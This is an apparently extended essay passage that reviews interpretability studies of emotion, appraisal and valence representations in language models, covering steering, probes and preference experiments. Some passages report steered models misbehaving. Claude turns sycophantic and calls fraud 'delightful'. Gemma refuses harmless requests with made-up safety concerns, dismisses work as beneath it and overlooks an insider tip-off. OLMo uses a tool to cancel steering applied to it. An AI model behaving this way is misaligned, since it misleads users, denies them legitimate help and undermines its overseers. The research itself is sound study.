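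Valence affects some behaviours more than others. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user), and subtracting it made Claude harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made Claude harsher. Sun and colleagues steered models along valence and arousal instead of particular emotions. At full strength, steering along the valence axis raised the pleasantness of Llama's writing by 0.75 or lowered it by 0.73 on a five-point scale. Steering along the arousal axis changed the writing's intensity but had almost no effect on its pleasantness. Steering along the two axes also affected how often the models refused requests and how readily they agreed with users. So these models have a general internal tone that influences what they write, and the emotion vectors in Claude seem to contain such a tone along with something more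 specific.

One sycophancy example shows how a vector with no object can change the evaluation of a particular thing. A user believes that their paintings predict the future, including a flood, and is now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude replied politely that people notice coincidences and forget the misses. With "loving" added, it told the user not to fear their "gift" and to paint with intention. The paintings came from the user's message rather than the vector, but the steered reply treated them as precious. This fits Russell's account, in which a general feeling turns into a view of whatever is at hand, although a warm style of writing would be enough to explain it.

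### What the anger is about

In the transcript about the game with young, lower-income players, we can tell what the anger is about from Claude's reasoning, which mentions a "vulnerable demographic" and players with gambling problems. The "angry" scores alone would show when the anger rose and fell, but not what it was about.

The position of the highest score is an unreliable clue to an emotion's object. In another transcript, a user asks about a contract they say they have attached, but there is no attachment. The "surprised" score is low on the user's message and jumps during Claude's reasoning, at "However", "I don't see" and "There's no file". These words express the discovery that the contract is missing. The object of the surprise is the missing contract, which the user had already mentioned without any effect on the score.

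Hollowell tested 171 emotion vectors in Gemma on 47,274 ordinary documents. For 90 of them, the highest score fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". This happened even more often with randomly chosen directions, so the emotion vectors aren't unusually bad. They tend to peak in emotional passages, but the peak's position within a passage is a poor guide to where the emotion is, let alone to its object. In 36 cases, the peak fell on the digit in a placeholder for a person's name, such as "NAME_1". That might mean that the model stores emotions at the names of the people who have them, as the state reading would predict, or it might be an accident of how the documents were anonymised.

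The fear vectors were especially alike. Hollowell took the 20 highest-scoring passages for each of 16 fear words and found only 72 distinct peaks among the 320 passages. In these passages, the vectors behaved like a single detector of racing hearts. This may be because Claude wrote the original stories under instructions to convey the emotion through things like physical sensations and body language. Stories that described the threat and left out the pounding heart might have produced vectors that respond to threats. So the result may not favour the state reading, even though a racing heart belongs to the frightened person and not to the danger.

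Steering shows more clearly what the vectors lack. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude how an unspecified "he" feels, adding one vector at a time, and Claude made up a situation to match. With "nervous", he was waiting for a doctor to speak, and with "desperate", he had called someone 58 times. When they asked "What just happened?" instead, Claude nearly always replied that it had no information, whichever vector they added. If the "desperate" vector represented a definite situation, as Peiris suspects, one might expect Claude to use it to answer that question too. The vector evidently doesn't specify a particular event, but it could still represent something as general as having few options left, which would not be enough to answer the question.

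In another test, a character called David is afraid because Jack has threatened to kill him over a $30,000 debt. A friend offers to help. Without steering, David answers that he is afraid Jack is going to kill him. When the researchers subtracted the "afraid" vector, David said that he was "in a bit of a bind", that he owed Jack the money and that Jack was threatening to kill him. He no longer expressed fear but still described the threat, so the model represents the facts about Jack separately from the fear, much as Deonna and Teroni say that an emotion gets its object from some other state. The effect on the appraisal is less clear. David seems to have lost some of his sense of danger along with his fear, since "a bit of a bind" understates a death threat, but the wording of a single short example is weak evidence.

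The paper comes closest to changing the object of an emotion when it compares two kinds of message. Some reported an injustice to a third party, such as a neighbour who beat his children for years while everyone looked away. Others attacked Claude itself, for example by calling it completely useless. The attacks raised the "anger deflection" score on Claude's turn but not the ordinary "angry" score, and Claude answered calmly. The reports of injustice did not raise the deflection score, because Claude didn't hold back its negative reaction.

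These results don't establish that the model distinguishes anger on someone else's behalf from anger at an insult to itself, because the two sets of messages differ in much more than the target. The user is hostile in one set and upset or appalled in the other, and Claude's training may simply have taught it to stay calm under abuse. The deflection score also rose for some messages full of praise, which the researchers can't explain. A fair comparison would keep the offence and the user's manner the same and change only the victim or the culprit.

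## Do language models represent separate appraisals, such as who is responsible?

Researchers can look for blame directly, rather than extracting an "angry" vector and examining what it contains. They have people rate how responsible someone else was for an event, then train a probe to predict those ratings from a model's activations on a description of the event. The same method works for pleasantness, predictability and the other appraisals that psychologists list.

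A successful probe could support the claim that the model represents "someone else is responsible", which in the gate example would be true whether Tom or the postman left the gate open. It could instead support the more specific claim that the model represents who is responsible and for what, such as Tom for leaving the gate open. Most experiments so far test only the first claim.

### Where a model works out the emotion

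*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,800 short texts in which people described an event that had made them feel a particular emotion. The texts are labeled with 13 emotions, counting "neutral". The writers of the texts also rated their events from 1 to 5 on 23 appraisals. "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labeled "pride" and rated 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, the extent to which someone else caused the event. "A housemate came at me with a knife" is labeled "fear" and rated 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency.

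The researchers gave the descriptions to ten models from five families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed two solved examples, such as "My dog died last week" with the answer "sadness", and ended where the model had to supply the next answer. The researchers took the most probable of the 13 labels as the model's answer. The models' answers matched the writer's about 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and about 7% for guessing. The researchers used only the descriptions with matching answers in the rest of the study, at least 2,700 for each model.

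They first trained linear probes to identify the emotion at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Accuracy rose up to the middle layers and then levelled off, at layer 10 of 16 in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B.

A model may not use what a probe can detect, so the next experiments used activation patching. This means running the model on one description, saving some of its activations, and pasting them into a run on a second description. If activations from the knife attack make the model answer "fear" for the cobbler, they carried the information that determined the answer.

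Pasting the output of attention worked only in a band of middle layers, around layers 9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B. Pasting the feedforward output worked slightly later. Deleting attention outputs after layer 10 hardly changed the answers, even when this was done at every token. Layer 9 was also the first in which the last token attended to emotionally important words. So attention in the middle layers seems to collect the emotional information that the model needs for its answer. When the task was instead to repeat the first word of the description, the final layers mattered most, so the model doesn't handle every question in this format the same way.

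But the researchers counted patching as a success when the model's answer changed from "pride" to "fear", and didn't test whether patching also transferred the housemate or the knife. They could have tested this by letting the model continue and explain what the writer was afraid of.

### Changing one appraisal at a time

For each appraisal $a$, Tak and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the writer's rating from the activation $x$:

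$$\hat r_a = v_a \cdot x + b_a$$

The weights $v_a$ serve as the appraisal's vector. Vectors for different appraisals can overlap, because people often blame somebody else for unpleasant events. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, and the vectors are (1, 0) for pleasantness and (−0.6, 0.8) for other-agency, the appraisal that somebody else is responsible. Adding the other-agency vector would lower the pleasantness reading by 0.6, so a change in the model's answer could be due to the increase in other-agency or the decrease in pleasantness.

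To avoid this, the researchers removed the part of each vector that the other appraisal vectors could account for. If $P_{-a}$ is the projection onto the space that those other vectors span, the remainder is

$$z_a = (I - P_{-a})\,v_a$$

In the toy model, removing the pleasantness component from the other-agency vector leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length one. Adding the scaled vector raises the other-agency reading by 0.8 and does not change the pleasantness reading. The other appraisals stay fixed only in the sense that their probes give the same readings at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers could still recompute them, and an appraisal without a vector of its own could change unnoticed.

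Adding or subtracting these vectors at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B shifted which emotions the model named, and the shifts grew with the amount added.

| Pleasantness | Other-agency | Answers that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Fixed | Joy and pride |
| Lowered | Fixed | Sadness, guilt and anger |
| Fixed | Raised | Anger |
| Fixed | Lowered | Guilt |
| Raised | Raised | Joy |
| Raised | Lowered | Pride, while joy disappeared |
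| Lowered | Raised | Anger |
| Lowered | Lowered | Guilt and fear, while anger disappeared |

Making a pleasant event less predictable moved answers from pride to surprise, as appraisal theory would suggest. In the earliest layers, the same kind of intervention produced shifts that made little psychological sense, and in the last layers it had little effect.

The paper's leading example is that raising self-agency should move a model from sadness to guilt, but it reports interventions only on pleasantness, other-agency and predictability. The closest intervention was lowering other-agency, which made guilt more common. But if nobody else was responsible, either the writer was or no one was, and the latter should produce sadness.

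For *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, Zhan, Ong and Li (2023) had annotators read 241 Reddit posts about COVID-19 and separately rate the responsibility of the narrator, other people, and circumstances beyond anyone's control. Crowd-enVENT also has separate ratings for the writer's own responsibility and the situation's, so researchers could test the move from sadness to guilt on the same data.

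### Appraisals or answers?

A simpler mechanism could explain the shifts in the table. The probes use the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to name an emotion. Suppose angry writers rated other-agency 4.5 on average and guilty writers rated it 1.5. A probe could predict the ratings fairly well by detecting whether the model was about to say "anger" or "guilt". Its vector would then push the answer towards one of those words without representing responsibility. Keeping only the descriptions on which model and writer agreed makes this shortcut more reliable, because the model's next word then always matches the writer's label.

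Even the combined interventions, which look like the best evidence for appraisals, would follow from this. Suppose the two vectors are nothing but mixtures of emotion words:

$$\text{pleasantness} = \text{joy} + \text{pride} - \text{guilt} - \text{anger}$$

$$\text{other-agency} = \text{joy} + \text{anger} - \text{pride} - \text{guilt}$$

Raising pleasantness and lowering other-agency gives 2 pride − 2 anger, so pride goes up and joy doesn't. Raising both gives 2 joy − 2 guilt. Reversing the signs gives anger when pleasantness is low and other-agency is high, and guilt when both are low. These combinations reproduce the main result in each of the last four rows of the table.

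In the final layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the appraisal vectors are almost at right angles to the emotion vectors, but the probes still predict the ratings. A probe that only detected the coming word would presumably point along the emotion vectors, so the late layers probably contain something about appraisals besides that word. At layer 9, though, where the steering works, the two kinds of vector still overlap.

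Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals might only correlate with emotions in these models, or that emotions might influence appraisals instead. A useful check would be to train the other-agency probe on angry descriptions alone, because the next word is the same in all of them but the writers differ in how much they blamed someone else.

Another limitation is that all the appraisal interventions used a model with 1 billion parameters, and related models may also handle responsibility poorly. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, asked several models to rate appraisals for people with different emotions. Llama 3 was the only one whose ratings of self- and other-accountability did not differ reliably between emotions.

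A model's one-word answer naming an emotion may also be unusually easy to steer. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that directions for empathy gave at most partial control over how empathetic a model's writing scored, even though probes could detect empathy. The emotion-naming task also concerned only the writer's emotion, so "someone else" meant anyone but the writer. A 5 for other-agency in the knife attack therefore doesn't identify the housemate, and the description contains no other suspect.

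### Envy of a teammate

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, avoided part of this problem by taking their appraisal vectors from questions about the appraisals themselves. They studied the jealousy people feel when someone outdoes them, which depends on how much better the other person did and how much the activity matters to their own sense of self. For each factor, they used 200 pairs of short scenarios. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words.

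The researchers asked each model whether the other person's advantage was high or low, then subtracted the average activation for the low cases from the average for the high ones to get a vector. They made vectors the same way for relevance to the self and for a placebo, whether the day was Tuesday or Thursday. After removing the overlap between the vectors, they used them to steer eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Adding the vector for advantage or relevance raised the models' jealousy ratings and subtracting it lowered them, while the weekday vector made little difference.

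This is better evidence for separate appraisals, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers recorded the vector for the rival's advantage when the models were about to answer "High" or "Low", so the vector may include a general push towards high answers, which a weekday vector would probably lack.

Shou and Guan also conclude that the models represent jealousy as a weighted sum of the two factors, because a weighted sum fits the internal jealousy scores well. Their own scoring rule shows why a good fit isn't enough. It assigns a jealousy of 5 if the rival does better at something important to the narrator, 2 if the rival does better at something unimportant, and 1 otherwise. Importance therefore adds three points when the rival does better and none otherwise. Yet if the four combinations are equally common, a weighted sum accounts for 79% of the variance in these scores. A model could combine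 the factors in the same way and still look roughly additive.

Each scenario has only one rival. In one, a college baseball player stays on the bench while his teammate Mike becomes the starting pitcher. A vector could represent "the other person did better" without identifying Mike. Adding a second teammate who also stays on the bench would let researchers test whether the model links the advantage to the right person.

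### Changing the explanation

Researchers can also test the link between appraisals and emotions by changing the text a model receives. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 first-person accounts of recent emotional events, averaging about 95 words. The writers answered five open questions about their appraisals, rated 22 statements and chose from 20 groups of emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five observers each tried to answer as the writer would have.

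Observers often misjudge the writer's appraisals, and the researchers used these errors to test models. For each of the 22 statements, they picked accounts for which the writer's and an observer's ratings fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. They gave a model each account twice, first with the writer's explanation of their appraisals and then with the observer's. If the model uses appraisals, its predictions should shift in the same direction as the human ratings.

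For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5-9B, the predicted ratings did so for most statements, with moderate to strong correlations. Llama 3.1-8B and PsyLLM, a mental health counselling model, responded more weakly, and EmoLLaMA, a model tuned on emotion data, hardly responded at all. Predicted emotion intensity shifted most reliably when writer and observer disagreed about whether the event helped or hurt the writer. Negative emotion labels generally responded better than positive ones.

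Llama and PsyLLM were reasonably good at naming negative emotions from the account alone but less sensitive to the swap, so they may rely more on associations between events and emotion words than on appraisals. However, the swap can't isolate the effect of a single appraisal, because two people's explanations differ in wording and tone, and often in several appraisals at once. Sun, Gross and colleagues say the test doesn't prove causal reasoning. The models also did worse with explanations they had written themselves. GPT-5.2's score for naming negative emotions fell by about 0.10, from 0.63 out of 1.

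Responsibility was one of the harder appraisals to estimate. For the statement "Someone else is responsible for this situation", the typical error was 39% of the scale for Claude, 45% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for human observers. Claude's error was only 18% on whether the situation mattered to the writer.

Such a rating also doesn't identify who or what was responsible, but one of the open questions asks "who or what" was most responsible. Human judges chose Claude's answers to this question as the closest to the writer's more often than those of any other model or of the human observers. Claude can evidently often work out who is responsible when asked. We can't tell from this how its activations represent the answer, or whether they represent it before the question is asked.

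### A general, a platoon leader and a soldier

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, come closest to probing for who is responsible. In one of their stories, a general orders a strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning building A, but the platoon leader and the soldier under the leader's command do. The platoon leader picks building A anyway, and the strike injures the workers. The researchers asked models how much responsibility, and separately how much blame, each of the three should bear.

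They also labelled each person on five factors: whether the person acted deliberately, acted freely, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. They trained probes for these factors on five models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the activation just before the model gave its verdict. For the constructed stories, they tested the probes on types of event absent from the training data, such as a military strike after training on traffic accidents and drownings. In the three largest models, the probes for deliberate action and duty were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes for foreseeability were less accurate.

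In the story, the platoon leader knew about the workers and the general didn't, so a probe can get both right only if the activation depends on whom the question is about. The model must therefore have retrieved facts about a particular person, rather than only representing that someone is responsible.

The high score for duty may overstate how well the models represent it. In the constructed stories, duty comes with a person's role, so the probe could do well by detecting that the question was about a parent or a supervisor. Foreknowledge is the better test because it varied independently in every story template, and the probes did worse on it. The models had also just written out their reasoning, so the probes may partly have detected conclusions already in the text.

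Yu and colleagues steered the models along each factor, after reducing its overlap with the others. About 60% and 80% of the way through the layers, strengthening "deliberate" or "duty" raised responsibility and blame in all five models, and weakening them lowered both. The effects were reliably larger than those of random vectors of the same size. One of the five was Llama 3.2 1B, the model that Tak and colleagues had steered. Yet when this model ranked the people in a story by blame, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.009 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.702 for Grok 4.3, the best of 32 models. Steering along a vector for duty can therefore change a model's verdicts even when the model can barely identify who deserves the blame.

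The evidence reasonably supports the claim that larger models represent general appraisals, such as that someone acted deliberately or had a duty. The evidence that they represent who is responsible, and for what, is much weaker. Yu and colleagues show that a model can retrieve facts about a person, but the question supplies the person's name, and the direction for "deliberate" is the same for the general and the soldier. The probes also can't show what a person is responsible for, because each constructed story has only one harmful outcome.

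A stricter test would use a story with two culprits. In one version, Tom lets out Maria's dog and the postman breaks her window; in the other, they switch roles. Maria would agree in both versions that someone else is responsible, so a probe for that appraisal could give the same score each time. A probe that detects who did what would have to distinguish the two versions.

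## Do language models attach value to particular things?

Judging whether a thing is good or bad is simpler than judging who is to blame for it, and researchers can study the simpler judgment through choices. They offer a model two items in one prompt and see which it picks. The prompt's overall pleasant or unpleasant tone would affect both items equally, so a consistent preference for one means the model treats them differently. In 2026, three groups used such choices to test whether a model can attach positive or negative value to a particular item.

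### Sixty-four activities

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might do, such as solving mathematical puzzles, being interrupted in the middle of an explanation, or helping to plan a terrorist attack. They asked the model to choose between the activities in each pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. From the answers they calculated an Elo score for each activity, like the ratings chess players get from their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

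In a separate prompt, the researchers asked how Claude would feel about each activity and recorded the emotion scores on the words that named it. Across the activities, the "blissful" score correlated with Elo rating at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74.

Much of this correlation comes from the harmful activities. Sixteen of the 64 activities are in the categories "Misaligned" and "Unsafe", and without them the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.49 for "blissful". Some of the other scores are odd. Working on something boring had an Elo score of 1159, but its "blissful" score was more than twice that of being trusted with something important. The most popular activity, openly admitting uncertainty, had a "blissful" score close to zero.

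The researchers then divided the activities into two groups of 32. They added an emotion vector on the words for the activities in one group, left the other group alone, and repeated the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, the chance of winning against an item rated $\Delta$ points lower is

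$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

so an activity that had been level with its rival would now win 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% of the time with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation with preference (0.85).

These effects are large for a vector added to a few words, but the vector was also strong. It was half the length of a typical activation, ten times the relative strength used in the blackmail test. When the researchers added "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 and asked Claude to describe the fraud, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used for the preference test, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter. So Claude may have preferred some steered activities partly because it no longer recognized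 what they were.

*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, an independent replication with Llama 3.1 8B, found that 139 of the 171 emotion vectors correlated at least modestly with the model's preferences. But steering with vectors that correlated with liking an activity made the model less likely to choose it. In Claude, the correlations were similar at every depth, while steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. An emotion vector's score may therefore predict a choice without influencing it.

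The preference results also provide little evidence about particular emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that how well an emotion's score predicted preference depended largely on whether the emotion was pleasant (0.76). Most of us would call fraud cruel and a thank-you pleasant even if we had no stake in either. The "hostile" score could likewise be an accurate description of an activity that Claude avoids for other reasons.

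### Recognising a maths problem and wanting to solve it

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish descriptive from evaluative representations. A descriptive representation records what a task is like, such as that it is a maths problem, while an evaluative one records how much the model favours the task and helps to determine whether the model chooses it. If a model usually picks maths, a probe could predict its choices well by recognising maths, without detecting any evaluation.

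Butlin, one of the paper's co-authors, proposes in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that to evaluate one thing rather than another, a state must pick out an action, situation or stimulus and motivate a suitable response to it, such as withdrawing from a rearing cobra. A person who turns left at a junction only because of past conditioning acts without evaluating anything. Butlin is describing conscious experiences that feel good or bad, but the two conditions are useful even if models have no experiences.

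Gilg and colleagues collected thousands of tasks from real chatbot conversations, competition mathematics, harmful requests and other sources. They showed a model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. They then gave each task a number $\mu$, called its utility, that made the whole set of choices as likely as possible under the rule

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

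where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utility each win half the time. A task whose utility is higher by 1 wins 84% of the time, and one whose utility is higher by 2 wins 98% of the time.

The researchers then showed the model each task by itself, with no choice to make, and recorded the activation at or just after the end of the user's message. They trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from that activation. On tasks not used in training, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.83 to 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B, depending on the layer and the set of tasks. The correlation reached 0.946 in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

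A good description of the tasks might predict Gemma's preferences nearly as well as its activations do. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, compared Gemma's activations with the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a vector summarising its meaning. On tasks from topics missing from training, predictions from the encoder had a correlation of 0.35, and those from Gemma's activations 0.82. A reader objected that the encoder was too small, at 22 million parameters. A much larger encoder then did almost as well as the base version of Gemma, which reached 0.63 on new topics.

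Gilg and colleagues used the larger encoder as their baseline. The probe on the model's own activations did better, and its lead grew on unfamiliar topics. But the baseline was strong enough to show that much of a model's liking for tasks follows from what the tasks are. To isolate the rest, the researchers had to keep a task the same and change how much the model wanted to do it.

### "You adore cheese"

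The researchers gave the model instructions such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese", about eight subjects that played no special part in the probe's training. In the earlier report, the change in the probe's score on tasks about the subject correlated with the change in the model's choices at 0.95. The researchers then made the test harder by putting the cheese into a maths problem, which a model told to hate cheese might still choose for the maths. The correlation was 0.86. It was 0.88 when the instruction set the two against each other, for example by telling the model to love cheese and find maths tedious.

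The most fine-grained test used two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed in only one sentence, which made the character either fascinated or bored by a subject, such as TED talks on AI. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons between the two versions with Gemma, and in 26 of 28 with Qwen.

The probe must be responding to something like "this task suits the character I am playing", which is an evaluation of a particular task from a particular point of view. A general good mood would have raised the scores of the other 49 tasks as well, and the mention of a subject can't explain the result because both versions of the biography mention it. Of the results here, this one is also the closest to ordinary reading, because the researchers added nothing to the activations and the model combined a sentence about a character with a task that came later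 in the text.

Still, each prompt contained only one task, so the experiment didn't test whether the probe could tell which of two things the value belonged to. The probe worked best on Gemma's activations at the end of the message, and did visibly worse on activations averaged over the words of the task.

Results were less consistent when Gilg and colleagues changed the viewpoint more dramatically, by having the models play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. If the probe detects what the character values, harmful requests should score above harmless ones. They clearly did so only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of a reply they had supplied for the assistant. The gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank towards zero but didn't reverse at the end of the user's message in either model, or at the end of the reply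 in Qwen. The text encoder never reproduced the reversal, so Gemma's result favours interpreting the probe as a measure of value rather than of harmfulness.

Gemma's scores were also higher for true statements than for false ones, and telling Gemma to play a compulsive liar reversed this difference. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) reports a single dominant dimension in several models that encodes both goodness and truth. If this is right, a high score on "the dog is friendly" could mean that the model accepts the statement, not that it represents the dog as good. Accepting that a dog is dangerous would then raise the score, while disliking the dog would lower it. Researchers would have to vary truth and goodness separately to learn from such a direction how a model evaluates an object.

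### Changing the value of one task

The probe's vector can also change Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues gave the model two tasks, adding the vector on the words of one and subtracting it on the words of the other. With Gemma in the evil role, this could move its chance of choosing a given task from 6% to 94%. When they steered only one of the two tasks, the range was 26% to 72%. Gemma chose the harmless task when they added the vector on that task's words. This is evidence against the vector simply making Gemma more obedient to its role, which should have pushed it towards harmful tasks.

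The researchers found a similar effect inside a long document. In one scenario, a finance chief asks for help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Gemma would normally point out the problem, but it tended not to when they added the vector on the words describing the tip-off. In another version, a routine detail replaced the tip-off, and subtracting the vector on that detail led Gemma to invent an ethical problem 49% of the time. This happened 2% of the time when they subtracted it on an equally long neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt.

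Adding the same vector to every token had a more general effect. Gemma turned down work as beneath it. When the researchers subtracted the vector from every token, Gemma refused harmless requests and made up safety concerns as justification. The vector doesn't represent a particular task or email, so whether it acts as a general attitude or a verdict on one thing depends on where the researchers apply it. The position of an activation can therefore specify an object that its direction doesn't, as in the additive version of the dog and exam example.

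Steering with the direction had much less effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. At a strength that moved Gemma's choices by 94 percentage points, it moved Qwen's by at most 6. Steering up to 40 times as strong moved them by no more than 17 points. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, and other researchers have found that such models respond less to a single added vector. Qwen may still use a representation of value that the researchers haven't found a way to change.

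Even in Gemma, the direction may not normally determine the choice. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token, Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the choice also depends on many other directions. They claim only that this direction can be used to predict and change preferences, not that it is the one on which preferences depend.

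The researchers also looked for where Gemma stores its choice after reading both tasks. They copied the activation at the end of one prompt into another prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. In about 84% of cases, Gemma switched to the choice that the copied activation carried. When they replaced both tasks in the second prompt with unrelated ones, the copied activation still changed the choice in about 31% of cases. At the end of the prompt, Gemma seems to store its choice partly as "this task" and partly as "whichever task is in this position". A researcher who found a preference there would have to check which of the two it was.

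### Two meaningless zones

Tasks already mean something to a model, which makes it hard to tell where a value came from. Berg and Kaiser (2026) avoided this problem in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* by using places with names like "Zone W6" and "Zone H0", which mean nothing to a model beforehand. The design copies a standard animal experiment in which an animal receives a drug in one of two chambers, and researchers later judge whether it liked the drug by where it spends its time.

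Researchers made a valence vector from short first-person passages about pleasant states, such as relief and contentment, and unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration. The model then "visited" different zones several times each and described what it was like there. During visits to one zone, the researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting the vector. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

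In the first version, the model wrote its descriptions under steering. One zone acquired towering trees and birdsong with positive steering, and another, with negative steering, acquired a silence that seemed to crush the visitor's chest. A preference for the forest could come entirely from these words. So Berg and Kaiser also ran a fixed-text version:

1. The model writes six descriptions of each zone without any steering.
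2. It processes the complete transcript again, and the researchers add the vector only over the visits to one zone.
3. They switch the steering off and ask for a choice.
4. They repeat the procedure with the same transcript and no steering at all, and compare the answers.

Every word is identical in both cases. The only trace of the steering is in the stored keys and values, which the model can still use when it chooses. The researchers measured the strength of the preference as

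$$m = \log P(\text{steered zone}) - \log P(\text{other zone})$$

and took the difference between $m$ with and without steering. In one transcript, OLMo-2-32B, an openly documented model, already favoured Zone W6, with $m = 1.78$, or odds of about 6 to 1. With positive steering over the W6 passages, $m$ rose to 3.53, or about 34 to 1. Its answer was "Zone W6" both times, but it now preferred the zone much more strongly.

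Positive steering made a zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so in five of the seven models: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. The result was not robust in the other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Any steering, whether positive, negative or random, tended to make a zone less attractive to Gemma, which would hide an effect of valence.

A model might also simply name whichever zone has an unusual mark. But when Berg and Kaiser asked which zone it would rather avoid, the effect reversed in all five models, so they weren't just naming the steered zone out of habit. When the two questions were combined into one measure, the valence vector had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. However, Qwen3-32B's effect came entirely from the question about avoiding, and Gemma's shrank at the highest doses.

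Three other vectors, for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow, affected the five models' choices less than valence did. Most models could still repeat the original descriptions word for word about as accurately as before, although Gemma and Mistral did worse at high doses. So in most of the models that Berg and Kaiser tested, a zone could become better or worse without the model losing the zone's description. In the steered descriptions of fraud, by contrast, Claude lost the content along with the disapproval.

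Positive steering made the zone more attractive even when the transcript contained only the zone's name and an empty reply. Models differ in where they store the zone's value. Berg and Kaiser combined the stored attention keys from a steered run with the attention values from an unsteered one, and vice versa. Most of the effect came from the keys in Llama and from the values in Qwen3-14B, while both contributed in OLMo. A probe on the residual stream alone could therefore miss some of what determines the choice.

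### Maya, Sam and the value of a place

The model might have stored "I felt bad in Zone W6", which is the state reading, or "Zone W6 is bad", which is the appraisal reading. To try to separate the two, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts so that a character called Maya visited the zones. They steered only over the passages about her visits, not over the instructions or the zone's name, and then asked the model to choose for itself.

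If the steering created a state that belonged to the visitor, Maya's bad visits should have mattered less to the model than its own. They mattered about as much, since steering Maya's visits had 1.08 times the effect of steering the model's own in OLMo, 1.01 times in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 times in Llama. These ratios depended on the wording, and were 1.20 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.69 in Llama when the question stated that the model would be sent to one of the zones. No model consistently gave more weight to its own visits.

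When both visitors appeared in the same conversation, the model distinguished between them to some extent. Its own choice depended somewhat more on its own visits than on Maya's, which counted for 88% as much in OLMo and 80% as much in Qwen2.5-32B. Its predictions of Maya's choice depended more on her visits. But the steering moved its predictions of which zone Sam would choose at least as much as it moved its own choice, even though the model had been told that Sam had never been to either zone.

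Sam has no way of knowing that Zone W6 is unpleasant. A model that represented only how the visitors felt would have no basis for predicting that he would avoid it, whereas a model that represented the zone itself as bad might predict that anyone would. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models attach the value mainly to the zone. They also mention that the models may simply be poor at tracking who knows what. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that fails to track who holds an opinion will treat it as a fact about the zone.

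In another test, each visit also mentioned something the model had been thinking about, such as trees or rocks. The researchers asked whether it would rather return to the zone, to the thoughts it had there or to the way it felt there. The steering did not consistently affect the answers about thoughts or feelings more than the answers about the zone. If the model had stored a feeling and only later worked out what that meant for the zone, one might expect the steering to affect the answers about feelings most.

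This resembles Russell's account, in which core affect becomes a feeling about something once a person attributes it to that thing. The vector came from passages about kitchens, car parks and lifts, which had nothing to do with either zone, yet the model connected it to the zone whose visits it was processing. In a separate experiment, at a stage when no zones were on offer, OLMo could use a tool to cancel steering without being told what the steering did. It cancelled strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4% to 5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. So the same vector can also affect behaviour without an item to attach to, as something closer to a condition the model is in.

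The link between valence and choice seems to come from later training. Berg and Kaiser ran the test on four versions of OLMo from successive stages. In the base version, hidden steering had almost no effect on choice. The effect grew when the developers trained the model on example answers, and almost reached its final size after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The valence vector hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.995 between the base and later versions. The base model could already represent pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and it learned afterwards to choose accordingly. By Butlin's second condition, the vector became evaluative only when it began to motivate choices.

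### From liking to fear

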